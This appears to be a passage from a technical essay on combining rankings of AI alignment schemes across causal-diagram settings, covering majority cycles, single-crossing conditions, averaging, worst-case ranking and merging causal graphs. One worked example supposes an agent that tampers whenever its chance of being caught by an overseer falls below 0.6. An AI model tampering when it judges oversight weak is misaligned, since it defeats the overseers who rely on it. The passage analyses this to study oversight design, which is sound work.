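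The requirement is stricter if the designer can mix schemes. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are never negative and three schemes score $x^2$, $y^2$ and 1. Any two of them tie along a straight line, but an equal mixture of the first two scores $(x^2+y^2)/2$, which ties with the third along an arc of a circle. The mixture beats the third scheme at $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$, where it scores 1.125, and loses to it at their midpoint $(0.75, 0.75)$, where it scores about 0.56. A majority vote over these three settings therefore favours the mixture by two to one, which reverses the ranking at the midpoint.

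Kartik and Kleiner's main result on mixtures leaves only two possibilities. Either every ranking depends on a single weighted sum of the parameters, or the scores can take the form

$$s_a(x,y) = v_1(a)\,x + v_2(a)\,y + w(a)$$

after a rescaling at each setting that changes no ranking. One version of the theorem assumes that the parameters can take any real values, that scores are differentiable and that no setting makes all the options tie. Another version allows limited ranges, which suits a parameter such as the share of harm an overseer catches. Its assumptions include sufficient variety among the options and at least one option that beats another at every setting, as M beats its inferior version N in the earlier oversight example.

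This result does not restore the guarantee, because the scores $x$, $y$ and $-x-y$ already have the required form. A designer who mixes schemes can use it to identify which scores Grandmont's argument can handle. For one parameter, the related theorem by Kartik, Lee and Rappoport ruled out cycles by itself.

Kartik and Kleiner treat the parameters as fixed, but a designer can choose how to measure them. In the example with squares, measuring oversight by $x^2$ and feedback by $y^2$ makes all the scores linear. The settings must then be balanced in the new units. Levels of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1 and 4, so an evenly spaced grid becomes uneven.

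### Families that branch

Other replies replace the line with a tree, a network of links with no loops. It matters whether the tree connects the schemes or the settings.

Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that one scheme beats all the others by majority if the schemes form a tree, every setting's ranking is single-peaked along each path through it, and the number of settings is odd. Elkind and colleagues give the proof. With an odd number of settings, one scheme in each linked pair beats the other, and since a tree has no loops, some scheme beats all its neighbours. On the path from this starting scheme to any more distant one, a majority of settings rank the starting scheme above the first neighbour. Their rankings are single-peaked along the path, so they also rank the starting scheme above the distant one.

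The rest of the majority ranking can still contain a cycle. Suppose a simple scheme H has three variants, A, B and C, that are more ambitious and linked only to H. A ranking is single-peaked on this tree exactly when H comes first or second. If three settings have the rankings H-A-B-C, H-B-C-A and H-C-A-B, H wins every comparison, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This cycle is harmless while H is available, but if H is too expensive, none of the remaining schemes beats both of the others. Demange proved that a line is the only tree that guarantees a fully transitive majority ranking.

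A tree of settings gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose a designer considers three departures from a baseline, one at a time. The rankings come from an example by Puppe and Slinko, but the settings are invented.

| Setting | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A-B-C-D |
| Slow feedback | B-A-C-D |
| Weak oversight | A-C-B-D |
| Inaccurate reward | A-B-D-C |

Each pair of schemes changes order across at most one link of the tree, so the settings that favour either scheme form a connected part of the tree. Any two majorities share at least one setting, and if connected parts of a tree all overlap in pairs, some setting belongs to all of them. The ranking at that setting is the majority ranking, so there is no cycle. If the designer includes only the three departures, the majority ranking is still A-B-C-D, though none of the three has that ranking.

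Varying one parameter at a time does not guarantee a transitive majority ranking. If the ranking is A-B-C at baseline, B-C-A under slow feedback, and C-A-B under weak oversight, the order of A and C reverses between the baseline and each of the other two settings. Across the three settings, majorities then favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle.

The guarantee is weaker on a circle than on a tree. Elkind and colleagues report that if the settings form a circle and the order of each pair of schemes can reverse twice on the way round, every possible majority relation can occur. The same is true if the schemes lie on a circle and each setting's ranking is single-peaked once the circle is cut at some point, which may differ between settings. In the first example of this section, going once round the point $(0,0)$ reverses each pair exactly twice.

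### Grids where each comparison depends on one parameter

Demange extended the argument from trees to median graphs, as did Puppe and Slinko. In a median graph, any three settings have exactly one setting that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. Trees and rectangular grids both have this property. In a grid, that setting has the median level of each parameter.

Demange showed that the majority relation has no cycles if the settings form a median graph and each ranking on a shortest path between two settings agrees with the rankings at both ends wherever those two agree. Puppe and Slinko proved a converse, that any set of rankings that never leads to a cycle forms a median graph of this kind once it includes every majority ranking it can produce with an odd number of settings. Every family that never produces a cycle therefore fits this pattern in principle, though the graph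 may look nothing like the designer's parameters.

The condition is severe for a grid of two parameters. The settings where X ranks above Y must include every shortest path between any two of them, so they form a rectangle. The same is true of the settings where Y ranks above X. Two rectangles can fill a grid only if a straight cut between two rows or two columns separates them. Each comparison can therefore depend on only one parameter and reverse at most once as that parameter rises.

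For example, suppose oversight alone decides whether scheme T comes first or last, so that T is never in the middle, and feedback delay alone decides whether P or Q is better.

| | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Strong oversight | T-P-Q | T-Q-P |
| Weak oversight | P-Q-T | Q-P-T |

The median level of oversight determines the majority ranking of T against each of the others, and the median delay determines the majority ranking of P against Q. The result is always one of the four rankings in the table, regardless of which settings the designer includes or how often each occurs.

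This condition doesn't require a balanced set of settings, so the designer can drop unlikely combinations. But it excludes trade-offs in which better oversight can make up for slower feedback. In the example with linear scores, A is ahead of B when $x$ is greater than $y$, so the boundary between them runs diagonally across the grid. Grandmont's condition is more useful for diagonal boundaries, provided the designer can justify a balanced set.

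### A path through two parameters

Two parameters may vary together. For instance, more thorough oversight takes longer, so a company might choose only among a few review procedures, from quick and superficial to slow and careful. The settings then lie on a path through the plane, and position along that path is a single parameter.

If the scores are linear and the path is straight, each pair reverses at most once and the majority relation has no cycles. If the path bends, cycles can occur even when both parameters rise all the way along it. For example, if A, B and C have scores $x$, $y$ and $-x-y$, the settings $(-3,-4)$, $(-2,3)$ and $(5,4)$ give the rankings C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C, which form a majority cycle. A and B reverse twice because A's score relative to B's increases with $x$ but decreases with $y$. If raising either parameter favors the same scheme in a pair, that pair can reverse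 only once on a rising path, whatever the path's shape.

Using a path also assumes that the designer will never face parameter combinations outside it. A ranking based on the planned procedures leaves out the possibility that reviewers are both slow and careless.

A safer way to reduce the family to one dimension is to show that both parameters affect the scores only through the same quantity. In the original oversight example, the score depends only on the share $t$ of harm that the overseer catches. That share might depend on the overseer's skill, the time available and the number of cases to review. If these factors affect the scores only by changing $t$, and $t$ is the same for every scheme, each combination corresponds to one value of $t$, and the settings are single-crossing in order of $t$. The designer then does not need a path or a balanced grid. But if slow review also makes the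 agent's feedback stale, delay has a second effect on the scores, and the family again has two dimensions.

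## Whether causal diagrams should vote at all

The conditions that rule out majority cycles matter only to a designer who has a reason to use majority rule. Several other methods never produce a cycle. The designer can average each scheme's scores across the settings, rank the schemes by their worst scores, or merge the diagrams into one and rank the schemes once.

### Averaging the scores

Suppose scheme R scores one point more than scheme M at two settings and 20 points less at a third. R beats M by two votes to one, but M's average score is 6 points higher. If the overseer misses a disaster at the third setting, majority voting is hard to defend because it ignores the size of the 20-point gap.

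Let $p_t$ be the designer's credence in setting $t$, meaning how likely the designer thinks it is. The average score of scheme $x$ is

$$\bar{s}_x = \sum_t p_t\, s_x(t).$$

Each scheme gets one number, so ranking the schemes by these numbers cannot produce a cycle. If exactly one of the settings holds, this number is the scheme's expected score.

Averaging and majority rule disagree over a wide range of credences. M has the higher average whenever the designer's credence in the third setting is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Majority rule favours M only if that credence is above 50%, even when each vote counts in proportion to its credence.

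Averages make sense only if a point is worth the same at every setting. If the designer used a unit 25 times as large at the third setting, the gap there would shrink to 0.8 and R would have the higher average, but no vote would change. A common unit is usually a fair assumption for a family of causal diagrams, because the designer evaluates every scheme by the same quantity $W$. The assumption is less fair if some scores are in dollars and others count safety incidents.

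When scores are linear in a single parameter, choosing between averaging and majority rule means choosing between the parameter's mean and its median. The original oversight example compares question answering (Q), short-horizon approval training (M) and long-horizon outcome training (R), with scores that are linear in the share $t$ of harm that the overseer catches. A scheme's average score is therefore its score at the mean of $t$. For the settings 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is 0.46, which gives the ranking M-Q-R. The majority ranking is the ranking at the median setting, 0.4, which is also M-Q-R.

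### Planning for the worst case

A designer who doesn't trust any credences can ask how badly each scheme might do. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on advising people how to reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. Several causal graphs often fit the same data equally well. In their mortgage example, the data do not show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs.

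The worst-case method looks for the easiest action that succeeds under every candidate graph, but such an action may not exist. For example, if a person can change only one feature, and under one graph that feature affects nothing the lender considers, every action fails under that graph. In a constructed test with 100 cases, the method found an action in every case with up to 15 candidate graphs, in 38 cases with 18 graphs, and in none with 20. A relaxed version requires success only under graphs that carry a chosen share of the total weight. With 20 equally weighted graphs and a required share of 80%, it found an action in 95 cases.

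Relaxing the requirement made recommendations less reliable in simulations with 20 variables and 1,000 cases. The strict method recommended 341 actions, of which 251 worked in the true model. The relaxed method recommended 436, of which 184 worked.

Even if no alignment scheme is good enough everywhere, the designer can rank the schemes by their lowest scores. In the oversight example, no score falls as $t$ rises, so each scheme's lowest score is at the weakest oversight setting included. At $t = 0.1$ the ranking is Q-M-R, with Q scoring 4 and M scoring 3.4, although M beats Q at the other four settings. If the designer leaves out 0.1, the weakest setting is 0.3 and M wins. The method needs no credences, but a single implausible setting can decide the ranking.

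Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the weights are wrong, which matters for both averages and weighted votes. With equal weights on 20 graphs and a required share of 80%, their method recommended actions in 205 of 500 cases, and 162 of these worked. They next put 80% of the weight on one wrong graph, chosen because it exaggerated what the actions could achieve. The method then made 258 recommendations, but only 38 worked. With 80% of the weight on the true graph, all 236 recommendations worked.

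A graph with 80% of the weight determines the result of every case in this test, just as a setting with more than half the weight determines every majority comparison. Raising the required share of the weight to 90% meant that an action also had to succeed under at least ten of the other 19 graphs. The number of successes under the misleading weights then rose from 38 to 115.

Their results also show that averaging can hide failures. In a model with three variables, a decision was favourable if the lender's score reached 0.5. When the researchers required only that the average score across the graphs reach 0.5, they could recommend an action in 99.3% of cases, but only 4.0% of those actions worked, because a high score under one graph had made up for failures under others. When they required the action to succeed under graphs holding 80% of the weight, they could recommend one in 93.6% of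 cases, and 84.4% of those actions worked. With 10 or 20 variables, both rules did about equally badly. Averaging scores is a mistake when only passing the threshold matters, but not when a gain in $W$ at one setting makes up for a loss at another.

### Merging the diagrams first

A designer could also merge the diagrams before ranking the schemes. The merged diagram would give a single set of predictions, and so a single ranking. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) studies how to merge causal graphs, using the example of an aid agency that combines several experts' views on the causes of famine.

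But a majority vote on each arrow can create a cycle. Suppose one expert thinks that crop yields affect famine and famine affects political conflict. Another thinks that famine affects conflict and conflict affects yields. A third thinks that conflict affects yields and yields affect famine. Each arrow has two votes out of three, so the merged graph runs from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields, and is not a valid causal diagram.

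Bradley and colleagues prove a theorem similar to Arrow's. With three or more variables, no merging rule can meet all of these requirements:

- It accepts every combination of graphs without loops.
- It always returns a graph without loops.
- It decides each arrow only by the experts' views on that arrow, with no bias for or against including it.
- It does not simply copy one expert.

Families of causal influence diagrams can often avoid loops. If everyone agrees on the order of events, arrows can only point forward in time, so no loop can form. Diagrams of an agent's successive states and actions already have such an order. Majority rule also cannot produce a loop if we can line up the experts so that, for each arrow, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. This is the single-crossing condition applied to arrows instead of pairs of schemes, and the majority graph is then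 the median expert's graph. Parameter settings form such a line whenever raising the parameter only adds arrows.

Merging can therefore produce a ranking where voting produces a cycle. In the earlier example with one, two and three permissions, counting control incentives gave the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority vote on each arrow gives every scheme its diagram for two permissions, so the merged ranking is B-C-A. But this avoids the cycle only by using the two-permission case to represent the whole family, even though one or three permissions might be just as likely.

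If the settings differ only in their probabilities, the designer has to merge those instead, and a simple average can destroy causal information. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.2, and the other gives each 0.8. Averaging gives 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both, but independence requires 0.25. Bradley and colleagues avoid this by settling the graph first and then averaging each variable's conditional probabilities separately.

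Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, merge only compatible models. Roughly, for every variable two models share, one must describe its causes at least as fully as the other, and both must agree on how those causes work. The merged model takes the variable's equation from the fuller description and preserves what each model implies about its own variables. Alrajeh and colleagues reject as unreasonable one requirement of the impossibility theorem, neutrality between including an arrow and leaving it out.

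Two settings that give a variable the same causes but different equations are incompatible, so this method cannot merge them. When models conflict, Alrajeh and colleagues assign probabilities to the separate models and to any possible mergers. The probability that an intervention works is then the total probability of the models in which it works, which is a form of averaging.

A designer can do something similar for a whole family by drawing one diagram per scheme, with the parameter as a chance node distributed according to the designer's credences. If the agent observes this node before it acts, the scheme's expected score equals its average score across the settings. If the agent does not observe it, the expected score can be very different from that average.

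Under the earlier scheme T, the agent tampers if its chance of being caught is below 0.6, while the rival scheme P always scores 3. With three overseers whose chances of catching tampering are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.95, T scores 0, 0 and 4, so P wins by two votes to one and has the higher average, 3 to 1.33. But an agent that does not know which overseer it faces, and considers the three equally likely, expects to be caught with a probability of about 0.62, so it works honestly and T scores 4 with all three overseers. Merging without the information link therefore makes sense only if the agent shares the designer's uncertainty, which it does not if it learned in training how often its overseer catches tampering.

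If the settings are rival guesses about one overseer, measuring how often that overseer catches tampering would be better than any way of combining the guesses. Similarly, *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) recommends learning a new causal model from all the experts' data if they can provide it.

### What majority rule has in its favour

Puppe and Slinko praise majority rule for treating voters equally, treating options equally, responding to changes in the votes and resisting strategic voting. Equal treatment of voters and resistance to strategic voting matter less here, because the voters are settings. Settings have no interests, so giving one of them less weight is not unfair, and they cannot vote strategically.

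A more relevant advantage is that majority rule needs only orderings of the schemes, not scores. An expert may be confident that debate beats question answering when the judge is good, but not know by how much. Such judgements are enough to compute a majority ranking but not an average score.

Majority rule also limits the effect of one wrong score. Over the five original oversight settings, R's average is 3.52 and M's is 4.84. If someone overstated R's score at $t = 0.9$ as 16 instead of 8.8, R's average would rise to 4.96 and R would overtake M. The error would not change any votes, because R already ranks first at that setting. But majority rule also gives a 20-point loss no more weight than a one-point gain, so its insensitivity to the size of scores is a strength only if an extreme score is more likely to be a mistake than a real disaster.

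Majority rule can weight each setting's vote by its credence, so that one scheme beats another if the settings that favour it have more than half the total credence. The conditions that prevent cycles still work, because they don't depend on how often each ranking occurs.

In a single-crossing family, the median argument still works with credence in place of the number of settings, so the majority ranking is the ranking at the weighted median. (If the credence splits exactly in half between two neighbouring settings, any pair they rank differently is tied.)

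### Choosing the settings

The modeller can influence which scheme wins by choosing the settings. Suppose they replace 0.4 and 0.6 in the oversight example with 0.7 and 0.8. The new list still runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and single crossing still guarantees a transitive majority ranking, but that ranking changes from M-Q-R to R-M-Q.

| Method | Settings 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | Settings 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
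|---|---|---|
| Majority (median $t$) | M-Q-R | R-M-Q |
| Equal-weight average (mean $t$) | M-Q-R | M-R-Q |
| Worst case (lowest $t$) | Q-M-R | Q-M-R |

The average ranking also changes, but M stays first because the mean rises only from 0.46 to 0.56. The worst-case ranking does not change because both lists start at 0.1.

With an odd number of settings, the majority ranking is the ranking at the median setting. The modeller can therefore get any of the four rankings that occur at some value of $t$ by choosing settings whose median falls in the right place, but cannot get Q-R-M or R-Q-M, which do not occur at any value of $t$.

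Evenly spacing the settings does not solve the problem, because settings that are evenly spaced in one parameter can be unevenly spaced in another. Suppose two reviewers check every case independently and each catches harm with probability $r$, so that $t = 1-(1-r)^2$. If $t$ takes the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the median $t$ is 0.5 and M wins. If $r$ takes those values instead, the median $t$ is 0.75 and R wins.

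Weighting settings by the designer's credences avoids this dependence on units, because the weighted median corresponds to the same overseer whether the designer measures $t$ or $r$. If the settings 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have credences 0.2, 0.35, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the weighted median is 0.3 and the majority ranking is again M-Q-R. Adding more settings near 0.8 would only divide the same credence among them.

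The designer still has to defend the credences, but may not need to specify them all. In the oversight example, Q wins the weighted majority if the median of $t$ is below 0.25, M wins if it is between 0.25 and 0.625, and R wins if it is higher. People who disagree about whether R should win therefore only need to settle whether the overseer is more likely than not to catch over 62.5% of the harm.

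### Fixed rankings and Arrow's theorem

Another doubt about voting is that a setting's ranking, unlike a person's, could not have been different. Philosophers of science have debated a similar point. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) treats criteria such as accuracy and simplicity as voters that rank scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can rationally weigh these criteria in many ways, so no single method of choice is right. Okasha noted that if the conditions of Arrow's theorem are reasonable for theories, no acceptable method exists at all.

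Michael Morreau replied that unrestricted domain, Arrow's requirement that a method handle every possible profile, does not fit this case. A theory that is simpler than another could not have been less simple than it, so simplicity can rank given theories in only one way. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, grants that this seems right at first sight. Accuracy is different, as Morreau accepts, because different data could have favoured the other theory.

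A setting's ranking is as rigid as a ranking by simplicity, or the rankings by moral values in Hurley's objection. By Morreau's argument, therefore, Arrow's theorem does not show that the designer lacks an acceptable method.

The designer still needs a method that works for more than one profile. Okasha discusses two reasons for this in elections. People want to settle the voting rule before they know the votes, and the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that justifying a choice requires considering what the choice would have been if preferences had been different. Both reasons apply here, since estimates of benefit and harm will change, and a designer who picks the method after seeing the rankings can choose one that makes a favored scheme win.

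However, these reasons support only a method that can handle every profile the designer considers possible, and those may be far fewer than all profiles. Suppose the designer is sure that every score has the form $b_x - (1-t)h_x$ but unsure of the benefits and harms. Different estimates can produce all six rankings of three schemes, and the six together fail value restriction. Yet each estimate gives a single-crossing profile, so the majority ranking is transitive for every estimate, except possibly when there are ties.

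Majority rankings can form cycles even when Arrow's theorem does not apply. The three rankings in the feedback-delay example are also fixed, and their majority ranking is still cyclic.

Okasha proposes a different way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, which Amartya Sen developed for social choice. Arrow's framework uses only rankings, but a method such as averaging also uses how much better one option is than another and compares those amounts across voters. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply with the same main title, objects that criteria for theories seldom allow such comparisons. The objection is weaker when every setting measures the same $W$.

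Okasha answers that a common scale is not always necessary. If each criterion has its own scale with a true zero and no negative values, percentage gains and losses are still comparable. A designer whose settings use different units could therefore multiply each scheme's scores across the settings, because changing the unit at one setting multiplies every scheme's product by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. This method does not work in the oversight example, because R has a negative score, −0.8, at $t = 0.1$.

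*Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) discusses grades, which carry more information than rankings but less than numerical scores. A designer could grade each scheme at each setting and rank the schemes by their median grades, which cannot produce a cycle. But coarse grades may not separate the schemes. If scores below 2 fail, scores from 2 to 5 are acceptable and higher scores are good, then Q, M and R all have a median grade of acceptable across the five original oversight settings.
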